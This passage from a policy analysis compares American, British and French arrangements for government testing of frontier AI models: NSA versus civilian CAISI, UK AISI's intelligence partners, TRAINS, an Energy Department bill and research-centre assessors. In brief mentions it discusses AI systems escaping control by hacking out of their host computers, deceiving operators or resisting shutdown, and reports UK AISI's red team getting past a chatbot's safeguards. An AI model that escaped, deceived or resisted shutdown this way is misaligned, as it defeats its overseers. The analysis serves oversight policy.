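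The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in August, "We want access to all the models", according to Defense One. The agency can act on what it finds by securing government networks, warning companies, and pressing a developer to hold back a model. VandeHei reports that it scrutinises unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows their release, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. CAISI seems to have had much less influence. It tested Anthropic's model days before the June withdrawal, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision.

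Supporters can take this as proof that a civilian evaluator gets ignored, but in Transformer's account the outcome depended on which advisers the president listened to, and moving the testers to another agency would not have changed that. In War on the Rocks, Martijn Rasser instead concluded from the same episode that Congress should create an AI security review agency by statute.

The premise also exaggerates how much of the defending the NSA can do. Hospitals, utilities and software companies must install most of the patches themselves. In CNAS's (2026) annotated text of the order, Vivek Chilukuri called it optimistic to expect poorly funded local utilities and rural hospitals to keep up with the flaws that new models find. An agency that sees the threat first can at least tell them which flaws to prioritise, if it chooses to.

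An agency that can act on a finding can also misuse it. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Congress that when intelligence agencies use AI in secret, the public may never hear of illegal acts or mistakes (*Statement of Matthew Guariglia*, 2026). He was discussing their use of AI generally, not model testing. Kosiba's answer is that people will always "double-, triple-check" that the NSA's use of AI complies with the law. But those people would work for the NSA, so his answer reassures only those who already trust the agency.

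### Risks other than hacking

The four premises best fit the danger of a foreign state or a skilled criminal using a model to hack. They fit biological dangers less well, because expert hackers have no special skill in judging whether a model's advice on growing a virus is sound. Uren thought that the intelligence agencies should obviously take part in assessing models, but he concluded that they should not do the whole job, because biological and chemical weapons are not the NSA's field.

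Knowing the adversary also helps less with biological threats, because there are few past cases to learn from. Cyberattacks are common, and organisations already exist to share information about them. Hersman observes that biological cases are rare and that government and industry have no established channel for discussing them. She still expects AI models to gain the relevant abilities soon. By 2025 frontier models outperformed 94% of expert virologists on a benchmark, although it measured knowledge and not the ability to make a weapon.

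Secure handling matters more in biology than in software. A software flaw loses most of its value to attackers once people have installed the patch, but no patch exists for a published recipe for a pathogen. But health agencies, vaccine makers and companies that sell synthetic DNA are mostly the ones who would act on a warning, so there is little reason for the NSA to hear it first.

A supporter could answer by proposing a different defence body. Hersman's former agency works against weapons of mass destruction, and Britain's Dstl employs scientists who study biological weapons to defend against them. This would preserve the case for defence expertise, but the NSA would lose its central role and there would be several evaluators instead of one. Biden's 2024 memorandum set a precedent for this by leaving nuclear risk to the Energy Department.

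The argument is weakest for loss of control, in which an AI system pursues aims that its developers did not intend and people cannot correct it or shut it down. There may be no foreign adversary to spy on. Most of the evidence would be in the developer's own training records and logs, and the developer would be the first able to act, by retraining the model or not releasing it. The NSA's tests could still help show whether a model was capable of escaping, since it would probably need to hack its way out of the computers that hold it, but they could not show whether it would try.

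## The case for civilian agencies

Most people who want a civilian agency to lead AI testing also want the NSA to help. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican from North Carolina, praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" in a letter defending CAISI. Uren likewise wanted the intelligence agencies to take part but not to "own model assessment entirely". The agency that owns assessment chooses the tests, judges the results and decides who hears about them, and supporters of civilian testing want that agency to have no intelligence or military role.

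### A voluntary test before release

*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) proposed that civilian agencies use test results to help protect organisations at risk of attack. It came out on 5 May, the day CAISI announced its three new agreements. Dean Ball is a former White House adviser, and Kevin Frazier directs an AI law programme at the University of Texas. Under their plan, developers would give CAISI any model with materially new abilities two or three weeks before general release. If CAISI concluded that the model put local governments or power companies at risk of attack, it would tell CISA, whose director could then draw on an existing emergency fund to help those organisations find and fix their weak points.

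Ball and Frazier chose a voluntary scheme because they found no statute that clearly lets the president force a developer to submit a model. The nearest candidate was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for securing supplies in an emergency, but they thought it a poor fit because a new model usually has little connection to any specific defence effort. If the government can't compel developers, it needs an evaluator that they will deal with willingly. Ball and Frazier expected developers to agree because a short test at CAISI would suit them better than a mandatory review and would protect them from blame. If a company released a strong hacking model days before the November elections without any government test, people would suspect the model whenever a county's election systems failed.

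The plan's weakest step involves CISA. To use the fund, the director must judge that a "specific significant incident is likely to occur imminently". Ball and Frazier argue that the mass release of a strong hacking model would probably be significant enough, but a test result is much better evidence of what a model can do than of an imminent, specific attack. CISA may also lack the people to act. *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (Brennan Center, 2026) reports that the administration has cut the agency's staff by a third, forced out nearly all its senior career officials, and proposed cutting another $700 million in its latest budget. The civilian route therefore needs a stronger CISA as well as a stronger CAISI.

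### Expertise beyond hacking

The NSA's benchmark covers only hacking, but developers worry about much more. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) lists biological misuse, autonomy and alignment (whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended) alongside cyber offence. NIST already employs chemists and biologists for its other measurement work, so supporters think it is well placed to bring together tests for all of these.

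Uren argues that no single agency has all the expertise needed to review models. CAISI also lacks some of that expertise, and its budget of $10 million a year makes the problem worse. It relied on Scale to write its chemistry benchmark, while the government contributed its knowledge of the risks and its ability to bring people together, Scale's policy chief told FedScoop. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* calls CAISI's funding precarious and says the unit lacks the resources and powers to evaluate the most advanced threats independently.

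One argument for civilian testing is that Congress could fund it cheaply. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that CAISI would need up to $84 million to do everything the government has asked of it. That includes about $52 million for four groups of tasks, the largest of which is developing evaluations and standards, at $24.6 million. The rest would cover computing power, contractors and other staff. UK AISI already gets roughly as much as the full estimate, so a civilian evaluator of this size is possible. However, the NSA could use the same money to hire biologists. The breadth of AI risk is a good reason to have a coordinator with many partners, but it doesn't by itself show that the coordinator must be civilian.

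Slow security clearances are harder to fix with money. A civilian unit that recruits from universities and AI companies may wait months before its new staff can read the intelligence that would make their tests realistic. CAISI's supporters answer that its agreements already allow testing in classified environments, as Nextgov/FCW reported in May, with help from agencies whose staff have clearances. The Federation of American Scientists suggests also using cleared testers from government-funded nonprofit research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. But the Federation wants the Defense Department to designate these centres, so civilian testing would still depend on a defence body.

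### What developers will share

CAISI can't compel companies to cooperate, so its supporters emphasise the trust it has earned. Budd told the White House that CAISI's experts had become a "trusted resource" for leading developers. Supporters expect companies to be more guarded with the NSA because it is part of the Defense Department, which buys their products and argues with them about military use. The Brennan Center recounts, for example, that Anthropic refused to drop contract terms limiting the use of its Claude models in domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and that a federal judge concluded that the department's supply-chain-risk label was an unconstitutional abuse of executive power. A company in that position has good reason to hesitate before giving the same department an unreleased model with its safeguards removed.

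Yet developers do confide in the NSA, as they did about the encryption work that VandeHei described. Confiding in the Commerce Department is not safe either. The June order that made Anthropic withdraw two models came from the department's export-control bureau, and CAISI is part of the same department. The Brennan Center says the bureau apparently acted on another company's tip about a loophole in the models' safeguards.

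Supporters can reply that a developer gives up much less by warning an agency about a discovery than by handing over an unrestricted model, and that CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence on the June decision. Both replies are fair, but the public evidence doesn't show whether developers give CAISI more than they give the NSA. The claim that they do is plausible mainly because of how the Pentagon treated Anthropic.

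The opposite worry is that CAISI is too close to the companies it tests. A unit that depends on developers' goodwill may be reluctant to publish bad news about them. According to an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, some critics also worry that, now that CAISI's staff report informally to the White House, officials could alter or tone down its findings in deference to the industry. Officials can also influence the companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes how companies learn to anticipate the preferences of an official who judges their models, without being asked. The Foundation was writing about reviews of models that the government buys, but a developer that wants a favourable report from CAISI has a similar incentive.

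Commerce also exists to promote American business, which conflicts with judging American companies' products. Supporters can answer that the Defense Department, as a large customer, has its own interests. They can also propose a law to protect the evaluator from its department. Such a law is needed because a civilian home has not protected CAISI from politics. The administration hired and fired a director within days in April, and the replacement left after a few months. In October, a White House official cited coordination problems with Commerce to justify moving senior CAISI staff to the White House, according to a report by The Information that Reuters relayed.

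### Methods that others can dispute

Budd's letter is mainly about publication. He had read that the administration had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings, and he asked the administration to let the unit publish "to the extent possible". He argued that researchers and companies that build benchmarks can learn from CAISI's work, and that its reports on security flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models help American businesses avoid unsafe products. Because this argument is based on competition with China, it may persuade officials who care little about transparency for its own sake.

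The scientific argument is that measurement improves when outsiders can find its mistakes. Suppose a tester measures uplift by comparing novices who have a model with novices who have nothing. An outside critic could point out that real novices have search engines, so the study exaggerates what the model adds. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) allows this kind of criticism, because it put a draft of the methods out for three months of public comment. Only people with clearances can criticise a classified benchmark, and they may be few and may all work for the agencies that built it.

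Publishing has drawbacks, though. Scale's policy chief told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test without gaining the general ability, so governments need questions that no model has seen. A columnist at Semafor argued that secrecy about AI testing could be strategically valuable for offensive and defensive hacking, which governments would want to keep private anyway. But an agency can publish how it writes, scores and checks its questions while keeping the questions secret.

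Juan Londoño proposes a similar compromise in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* (2026). Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, he accepts secrecy for details that could help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging one. This answers most of the objection for benchmarks and uplift studies. It helps less when the test method is itself dangerous, as with an elicitation technique that makes any model better at hacking.

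Openness also matters for work with foreign governments. Merve Hickok, in Tech Policy Press, predicted that very few of them would trust the NSA to certify AI systems, and noted that CAISI already works with American allies. Countries that share intelligence with the United States may not object to the NSA's role, as the Hoover Institution's case for coalition intelligence implies, but American developers sell to many others. Hickok also warned that foreign businesses will be uneasy about relying on models that Washington can cut off overnight. Her concern is reasonable, but a civilian department did exactly that in June. A civilian evaluator would probably find it easier to reassure foreign scientists about its tests than foreign customers about American policy.

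### What a tester can do with a finding

CAISI does not attack foreign networks, so if it discovers that a model can break into a common type of router, its only use for the flaw is to get it fixed. Ball and Frazier's plan builds on this by sending the finding to CISA, whose job is defence. They add that CISA would have to protect what developers share as carefully as it protects flaws reported by private security researchers, or developers would stop cooperating.

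Civilian testers do not use their findings for hacking. This is the most distinctive part of the case for them, because more money and better lawyers would not make the same true of the NSA. But it is easy to overstate, since CAISI's partners on the TRAINS Taskforce include the NSA, and a finding can still reach people who would use it for hacking. Civilian officials can also use findings for other purposes. A report that a Chinese model is insecure helps American companies to sell their own, and Budd praised CAISI's reports partly because they compare Chinese models publicly with American ones. Such a report can be accurate and useful, but a department that gains from it has an interest in which models its testers examine.

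### Two groups of supporters

Some people want civilian testing because they distrust security agencies, and others because it suits the industry. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade association for software companies, is in the second group. In May, BSA (2026) called CAISI "the right institutional home within government" for evaluation science and voluntary work with companies. Four weeks later, BSA also welcomed the order that gave the NSA a central role, praising its "structure and transparency". BSA seems to have supported CAISI more to keep the scheme voluntary than to keep intelligence agencies out of it.

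Other supporters of the industry object more deeply to the NSA. Ball, who has since joined OpenAI, said on a podcast that classified testing run by the intelligence agencies could lead to "a potentially very bad future where access to frontier models is gated", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *New OpenAI Hire Warns Government Monopoly on AI* (2026). OpenAI has an interest in wide access, but Ball was already arguing for testing through CAISI before he joined. In *Dominating AI Requires Understanding AI*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) reject the old assumption that testing must slow development, and argue that it strengthens the United States because the country needs to understand and secure its models to lead.

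Civil-liberties writers focus first on the power that secret testing gives the executive. Hickok observes that the June order requires no unclassified report to Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. She is also concerned that the NSA, an eavesdropping agency, gets early access to systems trained on enormous amounts of data about ordinary people. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* criticises the voluntary partnership itself. The order lets officials and a few large developers choose, without published criteria, the "trusted partners" that get new models early. It sets no limit on how long a model may stay restricted to those partners, so smaller companies could be shut out indefinitely. Moving the tests to CAISI would not fix this, because the companies could make the same private arrangements with a civilian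 agency.

The two groups would therefore build different institutions. Ball and Frazier present voluntary testing as the best way to avoid a mandatory regime, whereas the Brennan Center wants Congress to consider one. It argues that only Congress can create and fund an independent authority to test advanced models and potentially license them, and it doesn't trust the current civilian agencies to do the job after the administration's cuts.

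The developers disagree about whether the tester should be able to block a release. SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI preferred civilian scientists at CAISI to the NSA, and that one of its executives said it would push for mandatory evaluations. But the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the evaluator OpenAI proposed could not block a release. Eight days after OpenAI's paper, Anthropic proposed a system modelled on the Federal Aviation Administration, the civilian regulator of American air travel, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed its tests. Budd, Londoño and Hickok, who agree on little else, all want the government to publish more about its testing. A voluntary CAISI could do that, but it would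 not satisfy anyone who wants the tester to be able to stop a release.

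## The case for a civilian lead with defence and intelligence partners

Some people think governments don't have to choose between civilian and intelligence testing. They want a civilian agency to be responsible for the evaluation and to bring in bodies with secret knowledge through links the government designs for the purpose. Uren comes close to this view. Britain has built the fullest example of this arrangement.

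The case for a civilian lead depends on separating access to secrets from control of the testing. Testers get secret knowledge through clearances and secure computers, but how their findings are used depends mostly on who directs them and who owns the results. A civilian agency could therefore direct the testing and own the results while borrowing cleared experts and secure computers from defence and intelligence partners. This is difficult because partners rarely lend their experts without learning something in return.

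Suppose a civilian agency wants to know whether a model could help someone make a nerve agent. Government chemists know which steps usually defeat amateurs, and the agency's testers know how to get a model past its refusals. The chemists write the questions and mark the answers, and the testers run the model. In the process, the chemists learn how far the model gets and perhaps which prompts worked. This does little harm if they work for a laboratory that develops protection against chemical weapons. But if the subject is hacking and the experts come from an agency that breaks into foreign networks, the same exchange gives that agency knowledge it may want to use.

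### The British institute and its partners

The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) argued in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) that "only governments can run evaluations on issues related to national security", because the testers need very sensitive knowledge. Britain still put the institute in a civilian department. The institute would not regulate AI, declare any system safe or take responsibility for release decisions. DSIT hoped it could be a "trusted intermediary" for developers, which are wary of sharing information with one another, partly because of competition law. An intelligence agency would find that role harder, since developers have to believe that the intermediary has no other use for what they tell it.

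The institute's original remit included the effects of AI on society, such as biased outputs and harm to democratic institutions. The government narrowed this remit in February 2025, when the science secretary, Peter Kyle, announced at the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the institute would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. He also told the institute to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed", whereas the American framework of 2026 reportedly exempts open-weight models.

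In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle insisted that the institute's work "won't change". This was true of its tests for weapons and hacking, which the 2023 paper had already listed, but not of its work on bias. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, spoke of a "deepening partnership with the national security community", and the announcement and Kyle's letter named several partners.

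Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, helps assess models' dual-use scientific abilities, which could serve either medicine or weapons. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contributes expertise on hacking. It advises the whole country on cyber defence, but it is part of GCHQ, the electronic spying agency, which combines spying and defence much as the NSA does. The Home Office, the interior ministry, works with the institute's new criminal misuse team, and one of the team's first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

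The institute also belongs to the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government launched in late 2024 with an initial £8 million. According to Civil Service World's *Government launches Laboratory for AI Security Research*, its other partners include GCHQ, the NCSC, Dstl, the Foreign Office and several universities. The civilian institute and GCHQ are therefore members of the same research project, in addition to any contact they have over particular models.

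The *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, treated the Dstl partnership as a sign that the government was turning towards using frontier AI in defence. Kyle's letter doesn't support that reading, because it describes Dstl helping to assess what models can do. But outsiders can't rule it out, because the AI Security Institute's published research agenda deliberately omitted the details of its dual-use science work.

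Dstl also runs its own AI tests, and those it has made public concern tools for the armed forces. Government Transformation's *UK conducts its largest ever AI trial for the Defence Sector* describes a five-day trial that 200 Dstl scientists ran with the Royal Navy and the Royal Air Force. They collected data to develop and check Thales algorithms meant to help crews decide faster with less mental strain. Dstl's *Large language models (LLMs) solve wargaming challenge* describes a study with the engineering firm Frazer-Nash of whether language models could summarise the large volume of data that wargames produce.

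In this work, Dstl tests whether a system helps a friendly user, while UK AISI tests what the most malicious user could do with it. These tests need different methods, which is a good reason to keep them in separate bodies. The skills still overlap, because a scientist who has watched UK AISI test a model's limits would be better at getting useful work out of a military one.

### Money, staff and distance from the spies

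The AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to over £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. DSIT reported in its 2025–26 annual report that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models and secured access agreements with the major developers.

These resources affect who leads in practice. CAISI has a far smaller budget, so it needs other agencies' computers and staff as well as their secrets. UK AISI can pay for its own staff and run most tests on civilian computers, so it needs its partners mainly for their knowledge and can refuse their requests more easily. Its independence is still limited, because secret tests probably run on the partners' systems. The public facilities include Isambard-AI, a supercomputer at the University of Bristol, and a university machine is an unlikely place for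 such tests.

Some staff bring knowledge of secret work to the institute. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported that its employees come from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The UK government's official biography *Adam Beaumont* shows that the institute's interim director had been GCHQ's chief AI officer. Henry de Zoete was director by September 2026. Ordinary recruits face lighter vetting. The institute's recruitment notice *Expression of Interest* asks for a criminal record check and the baseline check for government jobs, so probably only some staff can read intelligence.

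A civilian evaluator that wants intelligence experience without divided loyalties should prefer hiring former officials to borrowing serving ones. Beaumont brought knowledge and contacts from GCHQ, but he worked for the institute. A secondee usually expects to return to the lending agency, which handles their appraisals and promotions. To hire, though, the evaluator will have to compete on pay. The New York Times put the institute's top salary below senior leadership at £145,000, and many of its staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies.

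The institute's place in government changed in July 2026, when a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up DSIT. A minister said UK AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. That office also houses a new AI Taskforce, which the government set up to drive its overall AI strategy and seek growth from the technology. Lionel Tarassenko, an independent member of the Lords, warned that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, equivalent to "three generations of frontier AI models".

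The institute already had close ties to political leaders, and the move strengthened those more than its ties to the intelligence services. Jade Leung had been both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In September she became its vice-chair and security adviser to the new taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

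On 30 November Burnham quoted a letter in which the institute told a parliamentary committee that it believed AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, though it stressed its uncertainty (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). An evaluator with a remit limited to hacking would have had no reason to write that letter, and an intelligence agency would probably have sent its warning in secret.

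Parliament had more trouble getting the institute's attention. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter to de Zoete, Byrne (2026) complained that his committee had asked in July for a meeting and received no confirmation until September. The proposed date fell in a recess, when members would be away. The delay coincided with the reorganisation, which may explain it.

### What passes between the institute and its partners

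UK AISI measures dangerous abilities, but other departments set the risk thresholds. In January 2026 a member of Parliament asked whether the government had a defined threshold for action. The junior minister Kanishka Narayan, in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), replied that the Home Office, the Foreign Office, the Cabinet Office and the Ministry of Defence manage the risks from weapons of mass destruction, including the thresholds, and that DSIT does not set them.

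This separates testing from judging the results, which the American order does not do for hacking. But when four departments share a threshold, each can wait for another to act, and Narayan did not say whether any threshold exists. The separation has also weakened since his answer, because the institute is now in the Cabinet Office, one of the four departments.

Little is public about what intelligence the partners give the institute. Kyle wrote only that the institute builds on the NCSC's expertise and works with the "national security community". Asked in March 2026 about the institute's capacity to research AI that evades human control, Narayan first mentioned the information it shares with companies.

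More is public about what the institute shares with others. It tells developers about weaknesses in their safeguards. According to The New York Times, the institute's attack team got past the protections on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and the team's leader said companies try to fix such problems and report back. The institute publishes some of its research, including its results on Mythos, which it released six days after Anthropic announced the model. It shares a good deal only with certain government agencies and companies.

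The institute's findings also feed into cyber defence. The UK government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes how a joint centre of the NCSC and DSIT tried frontier models on the government's defences. The centre's staff cited UK AISI's tests but wanted evidence from real systems, because a high score in a simulated network may not carry over. Supporters of a mixed arrangement want this division of work, in which the civilian evaluator measures an ability and a partner with a defensive job finds out whether it is useful for protecting the state.

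Access to models has spread the same way, which is more troubling. The New York Times reported that UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to get Mythos for safety testing. The model has since reached British intelligence officials through the institute. They may use it purely for defence, but access granted for testing ended up serving a partner that also spies.

### The TRAINS Taskforce

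The American version joins agencies without merging them. When NIST announced the TRAINS Taskforce in November 2024, the founding members came from four departments besides Commerce:

- the Defense Department, including the NSA and the office that manages the military's own adoption of AI
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
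- the National Institutes of Health, the government's medical research agency

The members develop new tests together, carry out joint risk assessments and attack models to find their weaknesses. The subjects include nuclear, chemical and biological security, hacking, critical infrastructure and "conventional military capabilities". The last is an unusual subject for a group under a standards agency, and the Defense Department has an obvious interest in the results for its own planning.

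CAISI chairs the taskforce, but NIST has not said who may assign work to whom. The members lend their resources, which suggests that they cooperate with CAISI rather than take orders from it. To run a classified hacking test, CAISI would probably have to ask the NSA or the Energy Department for people and a secure room, and wait until they were free. NIST also gives no rule on who keeps the test logs or whether the host agency may reuse the methods.

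Since June 2026 the NSA has had less reason to work through the taskforce, because it has a central part in a separate testing scheme and can deal with developers directly. It no longer needs CAISI's access to companies, though CAISI still needs its clearances and computers. A mixed arrangement is probably more stable when each side has something the other can't get elsewhere, as UK AISI does with its developer agreements and large staff.

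### The Energy Department

The Energy Department is civilian, but its laboratories design and maintain American nuclear weapons. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment anyone produces it, so a standards agency cannot write a realistic nuclear test on its own. Biden's 2024 memorandum therefore left nuclear risk to the department, whose laboratories joined TRAINS soon afterwards. The department already has the cleared scientists, secure buildings and powerful computers that CAISI has to borrow.

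Some members of Congress want the Department of Energy to evaluate much more than nuclear risk. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in September 2025. It would create an evaluation programme in the department within 90 days, and anyone who uses more than 10^26 calculations to train a model would have to take part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Nobody could release a covered model, including as open source, without complying, and the fine would be at least $1 million a day.

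The programme would offer classified tests with attackers as skilled as "sophisticated malicious actors". It would cover far more than the NSA's benchmark, including AI systems that deceive their operators or resist being shut down, attacks on infrastructure, and damage to civil liberties and the labour market. The department would send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days, and would have to propose options that could include nationalisation if superintelligence seemed likely. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

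The bill requires developers to take part in testing and supply what the department requests, but it sets no standard that a model must pass. A developer could therefore receive an alarming report and still release the model. The training threshold may also miss dangerous models as developers learn to get more capability from less computing power. The Energy Secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only if Congress approved it in a joint resolution that became law.

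The bill also shows that putting testing in a civilian agency doesn't by itself restrict how the government uses the models or make the results public. It would give the Energy Department the weights of every covered model without limiting what the department may do with them. The department has less reason than the NSA to keep a software flaw secret, because it doesn't intercept foreign communications. But it has a weapons mission and its own intelligence office, which is part of the American intelligence community. Developers would receive reports on their models, and Congress would receive summaries, but the bill doesn't require any results to be public.

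The U.S. Senate bill was still a proposal in February 2026. An earlier attempt to build up the Department of Energy's AI work, including risk evaluation, would have cost $2.4 billion a year for five years and is now defunct, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act* entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies.

### France's INESIA and its cyber agency

France opened its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, INESIA, on 31 January 2025. It is more a federation of existing bodies than a laboratory in its own right. According to LNE (2025), its four members are LNE itself, the national measurement and testing laboratory; Inria, the national research institute for computer science; PEReN, a government team of experts on digital platforms; and ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency. LNE has carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of AI systems for language, images and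 robotics.

Two offices steer it, Indiplomacy reported. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security coordinates security policy for the prime minister, and the Directorate General for Enterprise is the part of the economy ministry that supports business. They may disagree over whether to make public that a French company's model is dangerous, and sharing control at least forces them to argue about it.

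The French design is unusual because it includes ANSSI, a cybersecurity agency that does not spy. ANSSI (2026) lists five missions in its activity report: defending critical systems and victims of major attacks, knowing the state of the threat, sharing knowledge, supporting other organisations, and regulating. France leaves spying to other services, whereas Britain's main source of hacking expertise belongs to GCHQ, an intelligence agency. If INESIA finds a flaw in widely used software and reports it to ANSSI, ANSSI's job is to get it fixed, although it could also tell the intelligence services.

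The drawback is less direct access to secret intelligence. ANSSI learns a lot from the attacks it investigates, but it does not spy on the attackers, so it must rely on the French intelligence services to learn about attacks that are still being planned. The secretariat above INESIA handles national security for the prime minister, so it should be able to obtain such information. But how often intelligence reaches INESIA's testers, and in what form, is not public.

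### Research centres between developers and the NSA

An October 2026 proposal by Mingyan Liu, published by the Federation of American Scientists, would leave the classified American scheme in place and add an outside assessor. It is aimed at the NSA director's power to both set the threshold for a covered frontier model and apply it. Liu wants the Defense Department to approve several federally funded research centres to do the assessment. These centres are nonprofit or university-run organisations that do long-term technical work for the government under special contracts.

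Liu names four candidates: a national security centre at the MITRE Corporation, the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre for communications and computing, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. Each has worked on AI and cybersecurity, and none depends on developers for funding.

Liu's plan follows the example of FedRAMP, the programme through which American agencies approve cloud computing services. In FedRAMP, independent assessors examine the service and government officials make the final decision. Similarly, a research centre would examine an AI model, and cleared federal agencies would decide whether it counts as covered. NIST, after consulting the NSA and CISA, would separately publish criteria for the "trusted partners" that get early access.

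Liu concedes that the extra step would take time. A week spent arranging an assessor would use up nearly a quarter of the order's 30-day window. She considers the delay manageable because the centres already have the contracts, staff and facilities.

Independence from the NSA is harder to secure. Liu sees the centres' working relationships with the agencies that run the benchmark as an advantage, but they could also make the centres slow to contradict those agencies. The clearest example is the Institute for Defense Analyses' centre, which has long done codebreaking research for the NSA. An assessor that gets most of its income from the Defense Department may still catch technical mistakes, which is Liu's main aim, but it is less likely to complain publicly that the NSA has set the threshold in the wrong place.

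### The designs compared

The table compares the five designs on the five parts of placement. The Energy Department entry describes what the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would create.

| Design | Legal home | Who gives the orders | Who pays | Clearances and secure computers | Who owns the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cabinet Office, previously the science department | Ministers, close to the Prime Minister | The government, £66 million a year | Some staff with intelligence backgrounds; partners probably supply the rest | The institute, which publishes some and shares some with agencies and companies |
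| TRAINS Taskforce | None of its own; CAISI in the Commerce Department chairs it | CAISI coordinates, with no stated power to command members | Members lend resources | Members' own, including the NSA's | No public rule |
| Energy Department programme | Energy Department, under a statute | The Energy Secretary | The department; the bill names no sum | The department's own | The department, with reports to developers and Congress |
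| INESIA | Existing French public bodies | The prime minister's security secretariat and the enterprise directorate | Probably the member bodies | Probably ANSSI and the secretariat | Not clear |
| Research centres | Nonprofits or universities under federal contract | The Defense Department approves them; federal agencies make the final decision | Mostly the Defense Department | The centres' own | Probably the federal agencies |

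The Energy Department programme would have the firmest legal basis and the fewest dependencies, but only if Congress passed the bill. UK AISI has the best record of testing models. The last column has the fewest entries, although the fear that evaluations will support spying or hacking is mostly about who owns the results.

### The partner's way in

Each of these designs gives testers some route to secret knowledge, and nearly every route can also carry findings to people who would use them for other purposes. How much this matters depends on what is shared. An intelligence agency gains very little from a conclusion such as "this model can break into a small company's network", because it can run the model itself once it is on sale. It would gain more from an unreleased model, a version with its safeguards removed, unpatched software flaws, or elicitation methods that took the testers months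 to develop.

The partner's other missions matter as well. Dstl and ANSSI don't break into foreign networks, so sharing hacking results with them is less risky than sharing with the NCSC or the NSA. This suggests that a civilian lead should take advice from the partner with the narrowest mission among those with the necessary knowledge. That is fairly easy for chemistry, as Dstl shows, but much harder for hacking, because the people who know most about breaking into defended networks tend to work for agencies that do it.

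Where no harmless partner exists, rules could reduce the risk. A civilian evaluator could let borrowed experts contribute knowledge and take away conclusions, but forbid them to take elicitation methods or use the model for their home agency. It could log every session, report software flaws to the software's maker by default and require the AI developer's consent before giving anyone else access to the model. The British and American governments have apparently published no such rules for their joint work, though secret ones may exist. The danger is not new, since American intelligence used the United Nations' weapons inspections in Iraq in the 1990s as cover for spying.

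Strict rules can also weaken the partnership, because an intelligence agency that learns nothing from it has little reason to lend its best people and may keep its most useful information to itself. Supporters of the mixed arrangement therefore have to accept that some information will flow back to the partner. Their case then depends on whether the civilian lead can limit that flow, which is easier for an evaluator with its own money, staff and developer agreements than for one that has to ask its partner for a secure room.

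A defence or intelligence partner may also change what the evaluator studies. UK AISI dropped its work on bias when it drew closer to the defence and security agencies, and critics could blame the partnership. The rest of its research counts against that explanation. It still studies whether AI systems escape human control, behave as their developers intended and manipulate people, and the letter that Burnham quoted in November was about loss of control. Ministers, who chose the new name and remit, seem to have influenced its agenda more than the agencies did.

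Developers have the most immediate interest in where the limits lie. A company that gives UK AISI a model for safety testing may find that British intelligence has it too, as happened with Mythos. Whether the company agreed to that depends on its access agreement, and the government has not made clear what those agreements allow its partners to do.

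## Do evaluators need classified knowledge and intelligence staff?

How much help a civilian evaluator needs from defence and intelligence partners depends on the danger it is testing for. Most hacking methods are public, but American law keeps the design of nuclear weapons secret. For a model that might resist human control, the best evidence is on the developer's own computers. A test can be kept private without being classified. CAISI, for example, runs an unpublished programming test on an ordinary commercial cloud.

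### Hacking tests on simulated networks

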